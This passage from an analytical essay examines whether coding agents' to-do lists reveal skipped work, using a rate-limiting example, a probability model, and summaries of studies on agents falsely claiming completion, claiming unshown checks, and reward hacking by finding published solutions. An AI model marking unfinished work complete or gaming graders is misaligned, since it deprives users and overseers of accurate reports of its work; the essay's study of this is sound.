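✓ add rate limiting
✓ write tests
→ run the test suite
• start a test database
✓ update docs
```

The list shows that the test run is unfinished and gives a good hint about why. The agent had to depart from the rule that only one item be in progress at a time to finish the documentation. In June 2025 the list could easily have been the only place where the user saw the problem, because Anthropic also told Claude to keep its answers under four lines and not to summarize its work unless asked.

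With the GPT-5.1 rules for Codex, the agent should cancel or defer the test run. It has no status for either, so the natural way to do this is to remove the step and explain the change:

```
Note: full test run deferred, no database available
✓ Add rate limiting
✓ Write tests
✓ Update docs
```

This is adequate if the user reads the note. But another agent might decide it is "done" with the step because it ran the test command, and leave four ticks. That would violate Anthropic's rules, though OpenAI's rules for the plan don't clearly forbid it.

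Under the plan closure instruction, the final report should also include a line such as "Blocked: the full test run needs a database. Which one should I use?" The user then knows what went wrong and what to do next, whatever the plan shows.

In all three cases, "add rate limiting" is marked complete even though the reset endpoint has no limit. Anthropic's rule against marking partial implementations complete should prevent this, but only if the agent checks the item against the user's original request.

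## How can skipped work stay hidden behind a to-do list?

In the rate-limiting example, the skipped work stays hidden because one broad item, "add rate limiting", covers two pieces of work. The agent ticks it without ever protecting the password-reset endpoint. Skipped work can also stay hidden because the agent never lists it, deletes or rewords its item, or ticks the item before the work is done. Stricter rules about ticking help mainly with the last of these.

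### The requirement never becomes an item

Suppose the agent overlooks the reset endpoint when it reads the request, and writes the items "limit login attempts", "test the login limit", "run the test suite" and "update docs". If a database is available this time, the agent can complete all four and tick them off. The list is then accurate, but the reset endpoint still has no limit.

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *SWE-RPG*. They gave three coding agents 163 bug fixes and new features from real software projects, and compared each run with a reference plan reconstructed from the developers' solution. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the plan's points about where to change the code, 64.5% of those about how to change it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex covered 65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1%, respectively.

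These figures don't measure to-do lists directly. A language model judged coverage from the record of the whole run, so an agent could get credit for a point it never listed. The reference plans are also stricter than the user's request because they include constraints the request left out. But the drop is large, and requirements like "write tests for both" and "run the full test suite" are most similar to the group that the agents covered worst.

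*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses a rubric to score agents for omissions. The rubric covers missing files and other deliverables, missed edge cases, skipped checks that the user asked for, and whether the agent carried the job through from plan to tests and summary. An agent will probably put the deliverables on its to-do list, because each is a thing to produce. Edge cases and checks are easier to leave off because they are details of other work.

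Requests that the user adds partway through a job may also go unlisted. Anthropic notes that Claude may not create to-do items for very short or single-step requests. If the user adds "cover the reset endpoint too", the agent may treat that as a single step and leave it off the list, which then won't show whether the agent did it.

### A broad item covers the gap

The tick beside "add rate limiting" looks deserved because the login limit works, and agents make similar claims in their final reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In the most common type (32.4%), the agent claimed that something was complete when a required part was missing. For example, one user wanted a dropdown for choosing a domain. The agent changed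 a form and the server code behind it, got a successful build and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

The 32.4% is a share of the errors that users caught and agents conceded, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. It may well understate how common omissions inside a broad claim are, because users can't object to a missing part they don't know about. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints from Reddit, including one from a user who only later discovered that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files.

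Smaller items make skipped work visible. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and claimed to be done after eight. If its to-do list had contained only "fill in the cities", the whole job would have been ticked off. With one item per city, 13 would still have been open, unless the agent ticked those too. A list that long would be a nuisance in Claude Code, where the display shows five items.

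The agent also can't write down details it doesn't know. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests how well coding agents take over an existing project. In that test, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68 for identifying the requirements but only 0.27 for recovering their specific settings. An agent like this would write "add rate limiting" and leave out "on both endpoints".

### The item disappears or changes

An agent may delete "run the test suite" from its to-do list on purpose after a failed run, but it can also lose an item by accident.

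In *Take It From Here*, Claude Opus 5.5 recorded a set of layout requirements, including eight mounting holes of a particular size. When it wrote out the updated requirements in the same response, it omitted the layout, although the user's latest request hadn't withdrawn it. A model can lose an item the same way each time it rewrites a full list through TodoWrite or `update_plan`. The Task tools largely avoid this risk.

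Skipped work can also stay hidden when an agent starts a new list, because the new list may omit items still open on the old one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found agents that ignored requests to reuse an existing to-do list.

If the agent instead rewords "run the test suite" as "run the login tests", the user is less likely to notice, because the list still has four items and the agent can truthfully tick the reworded one.

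### The tick comes too early

Sometimes a specific item stays on the list, but the agent ticks it before the work is done, as it might tick "run the test suite" after the database error. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which proposes stricter checks on coding agents, calls this "self-attested completion", meaning that the agent that did the work declares success based on an intermediate signal. In its example, the signal is a server accepting a request to install a new version of a program, which doesn't show that the new version is running.

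A passing test can be an intermediate signal too. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to give every database table the same indexes, which speed up searches. Its code skipped tables whose keys already had a certain form. The agent announced "All tasks complete" after its two tests passed, but the tests didn't cover those tables.

Telling the agent to wait for approval before marking tasks done doesn't always work. Some users in Tang and colleagues' sessions gave this instruction, and the agent still marked tasks done without their approval.

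A user often can't tell whether an agent ticked an item too early or never listed it. In one of those sessions, a user asked for an item-by-item check of a finished task, and the agent replied that 10 out of 10 parts were in place. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed. The agent may have listed the column and ticked it wrongly, or it may never have listed it. A stricter completion rule could have prevented a wrong tick, but not an omission from the checklist.

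A correct tick can also become false later. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 11.4% of requirements that had passed a check failed a later one, after the agents made further changes. The agent in the example could add a working login limit, tick it off, and then break it while fixing something else.

### Finished work left open

The reverse mistake, leaving finished work unticked, hides nothing by itself. For example, an agent might update the documentation but forget to tick "update docs" before writing its final report. The user sees the open item, checks the documentation and finds nothing wrong. If this happens often, the user will probably stop checking open items and miss one that is open because the tests never ran.

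Some recent models often make this mistake, at least outside coding. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models handle simulated customer-service requests and label each reply with the stage the task had reached. GPT-6 Astra labeled every reply correctly while the work was under way, but only 48.1% correctly once the task was finished. Its wrong labels all named an earlier stage.

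Most of these errors occurred before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, or after the model had transferred the customer to a human. The model may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. A coding agent could similarly leave "add rate limiting" open until the user has tried it. That is defensible, but the user would see the same arrow next to this item as next to a blocked one.

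The rate also depends heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 5 labelled finished tasks correctly 63.6% of the time in the customer-service test and 98.8% of the time in a second, scripted test.

### How much skipped work the list reveals

A simple model shows how these problems combine. It needs three probabilities:

- *c* is the chance that a skipped requirement has its own item that stays on the list.
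- *f* is the chance that the agent marks an unfinished item complete.
- *u* is the chance that the user notices an open item.

The list reveals a skipped requirement only if it has an item, the agent leaves that item open and the user notices. The share of skipped work that the list reveals is therefore

*c* × (1 − *f*) × *u*

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let *c* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.6. Out of 100 skipped requirements, 80 have their own item at the end of the job. The agent wrongly ticks 40 of those and leaves 40 open. The user notices 24 of the open ones, and so learns of 24% of the skipped work from the list.

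If a better completion rule cuts *f* from 0.5 to 0.05, the share rises to 45.6%. But even if the agent never ticked an unfinished item and the user noticed every open one, the share would reach only 80%, because the other 20 requirements have no item on the list. Better completion rules don't change *c*. To raise it, the agent has to write more specific items, keep them on the list, and compare the list with the original request.

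A value of 0.8 for *c* may be too high, because *c* covers only skipped requirements, and an agent that forgets a requirement when it writes the list is also likely to forget it when it writes the code. Suppose a set of jobs has 100 requirements and the agent lists 90 of them. It skips four of the listed ones and six of the ten unlisted ones. Only four of the ten skipped requirements have an item on the list, so *c* is 0.4. With *f* and *u* as before, the list would reveal 12% of the skipped work.

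### What a checkmark is worth

A user looking at a finished list needs to know how far to trust each mark. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the agent really finishes 90% of the items on its lists and ticks 98% of the finished ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 items at two values of *f*.

| | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and ticked | 882 | 882 |
| Finished but open | 18 | 18 |
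| Unfinished but ticked | 50 | 5 |
| Unfinished and open | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a ticked item is finished | 882 / 932 = 94.6% | 882 / 887 = 99.4% |
| Chance that an open item is unfinished | 50 / 68 = 73.5% | 95 / 113 = 84.1% |

With *f* = 0.5, a checkmark gives the user very little information, since it only raises the chance that the work was done from 90% to 94.6%. If the checkmarks are independent, a list with four of them still has about a one in five chance of containing a false one. An open item is much more informative, since it raises the chance that the work is unfinished from 10% to 73.5%.

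A tick is weaker evidence than an open mark because the agent misuses it more often. The agent ticks 98% of finished items and 50% of unfinished ones, so a tick is only about twice as likely on finished work. It leaves open 50% of unfinished items and 2% of finished ones, so an open mark is 25 times as likely on unfinished work. If the agent ticked only 5% of unfinished items (*f* = 0.05), these ratios would rise to about 20 and 48, and a tick would be good evidence too.

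As long as both kinds of mistake happen less than half the time, an open item is a stronger signal than a ticked one whenever the agent ticks unfinished items more often than it leaves finished items open. A very cautious agent can reverse this. If it ticked only 48.1% of finished items, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra recognized finished tasks, and *f* were 0.05, then 98.9% of ticked items would be finished, but only 16.9% of open items would be unfinished.

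These percentages describe items as the agent wrote them. In the example, even a perfectly reliable tick beside "limit login attempts" would give the user no information about the reset endpoint.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula multiplies *c*, (1 − *f*) and *u* as if they were independent, but they probably aren't. An agent that thinks the request concerns only the login page will leave out the reset endpoint and also be sure that it has finished. *Loop Engineering* describes a related problem, in which a reviewer that shares the original agent's assumptions may just repeat its conclusion. Tang and colleagues found that faulty code and inaccurate self-reports occurred in the same session about 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. This modest link suggests that the same sessions go wrong in several ways.

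The averages can be misleading when *c* and *f* are correlated. Suppose a careful agent with *c* = 1 and *f* = 0.2 does half of all jobs, and a careless one with *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.8 does the rest. The averages across jobs are still 0.8 and 0.5. With *u* = 0.6, the list reveals 48% of what the careful agent skips but only 7% of what the careless one skips. If the careless agent is responsible for three-quarters of the skipped work, the list reveals about 17% overall, not the 24% calculated from the averages.

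Mistakes also cluster within a job. In Wang and colleagues' customer-service test, GPT-5.5 got every mid-task label wrong in 67% of the conversations that had at least two such labels. Most of the wrong labels gave too early a stage, so this isn't direct evidence about false ticks, but it shows that one wrong report often comes with others. The agent in the rate-limiting example skipped the reset limit, its tests and the full test run. If the user had an independent 24% chance of learning of each omission, they would learn of at least one 56% of the time. If they would learn of either all three or none, the chance is still 24%.

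The value of *f* also varies between items. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. The missing database is a similar obstacle, so the agent may be most likely to tick an item wrongly when it is blocked. The comparison is imperfect, because a model might reasonably consider its own part done once another system has taken the remaining step.

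The model also counts all skipped requirements equally, although an unprotected reset endpoint matters far more than an outdated paragraph in the documentation. Users may well notice minor omissions more easily than serious ones, since the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated more severe failures as harder to notice. If so, the list will be less useful than the percentage suggests.

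However, the formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It counts only the omissions that a user finds through an open item, not those found by comparing the list with the original request.

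## Do agents mark unfinished work complete, and does the list encourage it?

Agents often claim to have finished work they haven't, but it is much less clear whether a to-do list makes this more likely. In 2026 several research groups compared what agents wrote with records of what the agents did. The researchers mostly examined final reports and other messages rather than statuses on a list, so their results give only a rough idea of *f*, the chance that an agent marks an unfinished item complete.

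### False reports in real sessions

Tang and colleagues assembled the largest collection of cases, with 20,574 sessions. They searched GitHub for files created by SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with a coding agent as text, and found 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a dataset of logs that developers had agreed to make public.

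A problem counted only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed these episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it threw out the episodes that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two human experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more kinds of problem.

Inaccurate self-reporting was the third most common kind, accounting for 22.58% of episodes (about 3,600). The agent typically claimed success, completion or readiness too early. In 27.56% of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when a required file was missing.

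The 22.58% is a share of the problems that developers complained about, not the share of sessions that contain a false report, and it doesn't count ticks on a list. The data also leave out false reports that developers never noticed, or where they fixed the code without complaining. The second pass probably removed some real cases. More than a third of the episodes it rejected (35.68%) involved a claim that the agent hadn't done something, when the log might have left out the relevant tool calls.

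The episodes mostly wasted developers' time and reduced their trust. Across all kinds of problem, 90.50% of episodes did no damage to the project or its surroundings, and 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The method exaggerates this contrast because an episode counted only if the developer objected.

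Yang and colleagues measured how false reports in particular affect users. They followed 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. The median case took three more user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time to resolve. The means were higher, at 4.29 turns and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions.

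### Ten out of ten

A false report can look convincing. In the session described earlier, the agent reported 10 out of 10 and wrote that it had gone through the documentation checklist and the relevant code and had carried out an "executable verification". The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and immediately got an error, because a database column was missing.

The score resembles a fully ticked to-do list, but the agent wrote it in an ordinary reply, so the case is evidence about what agents claim in replies, not how they mark list items. It still gives reason to doubt that asking an agent to check its list will make the list reliable. The developer had asked for such a check, and trying to add one IP address would have exposed the fault. The agent may have run a narrower test or none. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the log, as with nearly half of the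 false reports.

### How many final reports contain a false claim?

Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and obtained 435 usable reports, each from a different session. One author compared the claims in each report with the record of the work, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

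The 37.24% figure measures errors in final reports and similar summaries, including wrong numbers and mistaken explanations of bugs as well as false completion claims. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the researchers' separate collection of admitted mistakes, so false completion claims are probably a large part of the 37.24%. But users had noticed those mistakes, and the mix among unnoticed ones could be different.

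One of their examples shows how an agent could wrongly tick an item. An agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and untidy formatting, and kept only the lines of output that began with "Checked". The only line left showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this line alongside error messages. If the agent had been keeping a to-do list, it could have correctly ticked "run Biome" and then wrongly ticked "fix formatting errors" based on the same line.

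Another agent added four files to a project's folder of to-do notes and reported "Pending todos: 6 → 14", when the total was ten. The agent counted again after the user asked how the number had jumped. The notes were project files, separate from any list tool, and the error overstated how much work was left.

*AgentSWE* (2026) compares coding agents' final reports with run records on a harder task, building or improving other agents. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. In one of the unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A tick beside "test the program" would have been correct only for an earlier version.

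This one-sided pattern suggests that agents tend to claim too much, which agrees with the earlier calculation in which an open item was stronger evidence than a ticked one. The sample is small, though. With no contradictions in 21 reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. An admission could also be misleading if the agent invented an obstacle to excuse work it had abandoned.

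### Unread files, complete reviews

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review every file in a folder. They then searched each agent's record for files it had never opened, which a program can check exactly. The five jobs included a security audit and a review of a set of mathematical proofs. Eight of the twelve models ran in their own companies' products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the other four ran in Claude Code.

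A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), although all the files would have fitted in the model's context window.

A second language model then read each agent's final message and any report it had saved. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it disclosed the gap. These figures count claims in final reports, not items checked off a to-do list.

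But the three outcomes allow a rough estimate of *f*. Suppose each agent had kept a list with the item "review every file", and had been as honest there as in its report. It would tick the item in the runs where it claimed a complete review and leave it open where it admitted a gap. The silent runs are harder to classify because a list item must have a status. *f* would equal the share of false claims if the agent left the item open in all the silent runs, and would also include the silent runs if it ticked the item in all of them.

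| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed complete | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap | Implied range for *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 74–75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 58–95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 10–76% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 53–80% |

The made-up value of 0.5 in the earlier calculations now looks slightly generous to the agents, at least for long and tedious work. With the other two values unchanged, the list would reveal between 9% and 23% of the skipped requirements. But the researchers designed the jobs to be hard to complete thoroughly, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. On a short job like the rate-limiting example, *f* may be much lower.

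The range for Grok-4.6 is so wide because its final reports rarely claimed that skipped work was done and usually didn't mention it. A to-do list would force such an agent to mark each item as done or not done. The user might then see many more open items or many more items falsely marked complete, and the final reports don't show which would happen.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a ticked to-do item wouldn't reliably mean the work was even almost finished. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

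Subagents didn't solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them made reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model. This matters for the Task tools, which let a subagent mark items complete without the main agent verifying them.

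Anthropic and OpenAI look for the same fault in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports published with a release) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. These categories all concern what an agent claims, and a company could score them without checking the agent's to-do list.

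### Checks that the user never sees

A statement like "I checked the result" can be unsupported without being false. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate category for such claims. The study gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks and used another model to label each run on 23 aspects of behaviour. One label records whether the agent checked its first result with a tool, showed a check by hand, claimed a check without showing it, or presented the result with no visible check. A similar set of labels covers what the agent did after the user corrected or challenged it.

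When the agents studied by Song and colleagues skipped a check, they mostly didn't mention checking. For two of Google's Gemma models, the "claimed not shown" label made up 2.2% and 1.3% of the labels for the first check, and 5.3% and 5.6% for the check after feedback. Presenting a result with no visible check was far more common, happening across 14 models in 59.6% of the cases where there was a first result to check. The Gemma percentages also include cases with nothing to check, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

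These were general tasks, not coding jobs, and the labels describe what the agent showed the user over the whole run, not list statuses. The category still fits to-do lists well. An agent that ticks "run the test suite" is claiming a check without showing it, unless the user can see the test output elsewhere. Once the list contains such an item, even an agent that would have left checking out of its report has to say something about it.

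Asking a model how it usually behaves wouldn't help much. In a questionnaire, the models chose "names its own mistake and corrects it" in 96.4% of their answers about how they respond to criticism, but they named and corrected their mistakes 22.9% of the time in the tasks themselves.

### The lists themselves

The studies above don't measure how often a to-do list is right. Even a count of wrong statuses wouldn't show how often the model was at fault. If an item stays open after the work is done, the user can't tell from the list whether the model forgot to update it or the harness failed to show an update the model sent.

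### Pressures and restraints

The list could encourage false ticks in several ways. For most of them, the companies' rules contain something that pushes in the other direction.

| Pressure | How it could produce a false tick | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| TodoWrite's rule to mark each item completed at once | The agent ticks the code before it runs the tests | The ban on ticking items with failing tests, errors or partial work |
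| Automatic reminders to the model about its list | Ticking an item is the quickest way to bring a neglected list up to date | The agent can also respond by leaving the item open or adding a new one |
| Codex's last call, with every step completed | The agent learns to treat a fully ticked plan as the way to end a job | The call applies only when the work is done, and the GPT-5.1 rules also allow cancelled or deferred steps |
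| Codex's permission to tick all steps after a single pass | The agent ticks from memory instead of checking each step | The ban on completing several items after the fact |
| Training that rewards an agent for appearing finished | False ticks become a habit that no instruction asked for | Training that rewards an agent for admitting failure |

The instructions in the first four rows exist, but their effect on how agents tick off items is an inference. That inference is reasonable for the instruction about the last call, because Codex has no status for a blocked step. It is weaker for the instruction to mark items complete promptly, which conflicts with careful checking only when the proof that an item is done comes later, such as when the tests are a separate item.

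A strict rule may also have little effect. Violating an explicit constraint was the most common problem in Tang and colleagues' sessions, at 38.33% of episodes. Those constraints came from developers, not from Anthropic's or OpenAI's standing instructions, but there is no obvious reason a model would follow one kind more reliably than the other. The pressures may be weaker for the same reason, since a model that often ignores the rule to tick only finished work may also ignore the rule to tick immediately.

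An experiment by Song and colleagues gives some idea of how far instructions can change an agent's claims. They told two Gemma models to claim that they had checked their first result without showing the check. This behaviour rose from 2.2% to 46.5% in the larger model, but only from 1.3% to 8.9% in the smaller one. The equivalent instruction about checks after feedback had almost no effect on either model.

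So the wording of a prompt can greatly change what one model claims and barely affect another. But this instruction explicitly called for the unsupported claim, whereas the to-do rules call for accurate ticks and create pressure to mark unfinished work complete only as a side effect. The rules' influence is therefore probably smaller, and it may well differ between models.

### Rewards for appearing finished

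The last row of the table concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. If the score depends on whether the work looks finished, the model can learn to make work look finished without finishing it.

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes a version of this. In the training tasks it studied, tests usually determined whether the agent succeeded, and they checked only the final state of the project. Some agents therefore passed by finding the published solution instead of fixing the bug. They did this in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% overall. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour during training, the share of problems solved through such shortcuts on three standard coding benchmarks fell from 28.57%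 to 0.56%.

This shows that training can reward an agent for something other than the intended work, and that better scoring can largely prevent this. But it doesn't explain why agents tick off unfinished items. A test that checks only the finished code neither rewards nor punishes a false tick, because the to-do list can affect the score only if the grader reads it.

Some graders do read more than the code, and a few have been easily misled. Yang and colleagues describe a model that Qwen trained to predict what a computer would return to an agent. The model learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised the grader's scores without making the predictions more accurate. A to-do list with every item ticked might also raise a grader's scores. But confident wording alone doesn't mislead every grader. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a stock persuasive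 answer, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

The best evidence that rewards cause false completion claims comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues recount that the company found its model o3 had made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI could inspect the training, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

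That change may have helped with impossible tasks, but it didn't fully carry over to tedious ones. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came after it, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Including the silent runs, they misled the user in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for results like these, but tested neither. The first is that graders can't tell finished work from a good description of it, so a model scores higher by claiming completion than by disclosing a gap. The second is that the graders make no mistakes, but the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them. The model may then learn to report completion whenever it reaches the end, instead of only when the work is done, because both rules lead to the same behaviour in training.

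The second explanation applies to a to-do list. A model trained mainly on jobs where it finished each item before moving on could learn to tick an item whenever it moves on. Its ticks would be accurate until it met a problem like the missing database. This could happen even if training never rewarded false ticks, but this explanation is also still a hypothesis.

### Does the list add to the problem?

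Agents make unsupported claims even when they have no to-do list. The agents in Song and colleagues' tasks had only four tools, for searching the web, running Python code, asking the user a question and delivering an answer, yet some said they had done checks that they didn't show. A to-do list could still make such claims more frequent.

Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of the problems in Tang and colleagues' sessions between February 2025 and April 2026, when both Claude Code and Codex gained to-do lists, but this is weak evidence that the lists contributed. Developers objected less often overall as time went on, so the share could have risen simply because other problems declined faster. The growth also wasn't statistically significant within either code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. The models changed over the same months, which would make it very hard to isolate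 the effect of a to-do list even if the trend were clearer.

Marking unfinished work complete looks like one form of agents' general tendency to overclaim. The list's rules may add to this tendency, most plausibly when an item is blocked and the agent has no accurate status to give it.

Researchers could settle this by giving the same agent the same jobs with no list, with a list and the strict completion rule, and with a list but no such rule. Some jobs would include an obstacle, such as a database that won't start. The researchers would check every ticked item and every claim in the final report against the record of the run. None of the studies above used this design.

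Studies of this question would need to examine the agents' final reports as well as the ticks, because a list could affect both. In a long session, an agent may write its report partly from the list, since the harness has replaced the earlier messages with a summary. An item falsely ticked in the first hour would then lead to a false statement in the report. But the agent could also see an item it had left open and mention a failed test run that it would otherwise have left out.

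## Do users notice skipped work when the plan is in view?

No published experiment seems to have compared how much skipped work users notice with and without an agent's live to-do list in view. The closest is a study of a spreadsheet agent, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). It compared a version that displays a plan with one that doesn't, but didn't count the omissions that users missed. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns users who check finished work or approve a plan in advance.

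### Passing checks and confident users

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check a coding agent's work. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, such as writing a function that adds up the charges on members' accounts, and controlled the code the agent produced. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed a set of automatic checks. In the remaining two it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail.

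Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a task only after the code passed the study's checks. The researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functionality, so passing didn't mean the code met every requirement.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, but average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

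Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught the defect, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they had and 3.49 when they had missed it. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though fixing the code probably accounts for part of the difference.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no measurable difference. Less skilled participants fixed fewer defects, but their confidence wasn't lower to the same degree. Less skilled users may also depend most on a to-do list, because they have more trouble checking the code themselves.

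### Where the checking broke down

Most participants tried to check the code, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks and missed the defect | 6 |
| Made generic checks and missed it | 23 |
| Tested a different risk and missed it | 5 |
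| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

More than half of the misses came from generic checks, in which the participant typically reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for.

The billing task shows why testing often fails to reveal skipped work. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could test a cancelled charge, get the right answer and learn nothing about refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero.

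In five tasks, participants had a result in front of them that showed the code was wrong, and they still didn't notice. This is a reason to doubt that *u*, the chance that a user notices an open item, is close to 1, even among users who look at the list.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but the share of tasks in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. By the second half they had practised, and many had learned that an earlier solution was wrong. One participant suspected a trap and checked more carefully. Users at work rarely get such a warning, so the 28% may be closer to everyday performance.

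### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they don't give a separate success rate for these tasks. The design almost guaranteed this result, because a comment explained why the checks had failed and participants couldn't hand in the task until the checks passed. The visible defects were also much cruder than the silent ones. In one task, the function returned an empty result.

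Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may undo this.

However, only six people had a correct task in between, and one more catch would have doubled their 9% success rate. Participants did about as well before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so if the six people's extra caution had just worn off, their rate should have fallen back to about 39%. Either the correct task made them less careful than they were at the start, or the low figure is largely chance.

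### From passing checks to ticked items

The participants had no to-do list, so applying these results to one is an inference. It assumes that a full set of ticks acts like a passing check and an open item like a visible failure.

The comparison with ticks is fairly convincing. Participants often accepted a pass as sufficient even though the researchers had told them it wasn't. One said that when both the test cases and the required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A tick deserves less trust than a pass because the model can add it without running anything. But the user sees a similar symbol, and nobody has measured whether users distinguish the two.

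The comparison is weaker for open items, because a failing check stopped participants from continuing and came with an explanation. An open item in Claude Code or Codex doesn't stop the user from accepting the work, and it usually has no explanation attached. If "run the test suite" is still open after the final report, the user can easily close the window without noticing.

The study also mostly tested errors, not omissions. The billing defect was the most like skipped work, because the task called for handling refunds and the code left them out. Participants fixed it in 9 of 12 attempts, the best result for any task. In a scheduling task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, they fixed the defect in only 1 of 12 attempts. People may notice a missing function more easily than a subtle mistake, but participants fixed another defect, which made the code drop people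 who attended more than one class, in only 3 of 12 attempts.

The missing limit on the password-reset endpoint falls between these cases. The user named the endpoint in the request, so they should easily recognize that its limit is missing. But the login limit works and its tests pass, so a generic check would give the user no reason to look further.

### Green ticks on a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the ticks themselves. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They saw a record of the agent's steps with screenshots for every question. For half of the questions, they also saw a list of the question's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

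The researchers prepared the marks by hand but based them on the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. The participants were therefore in much the same position as a Claude Code user who sees an item checked off before it is done.

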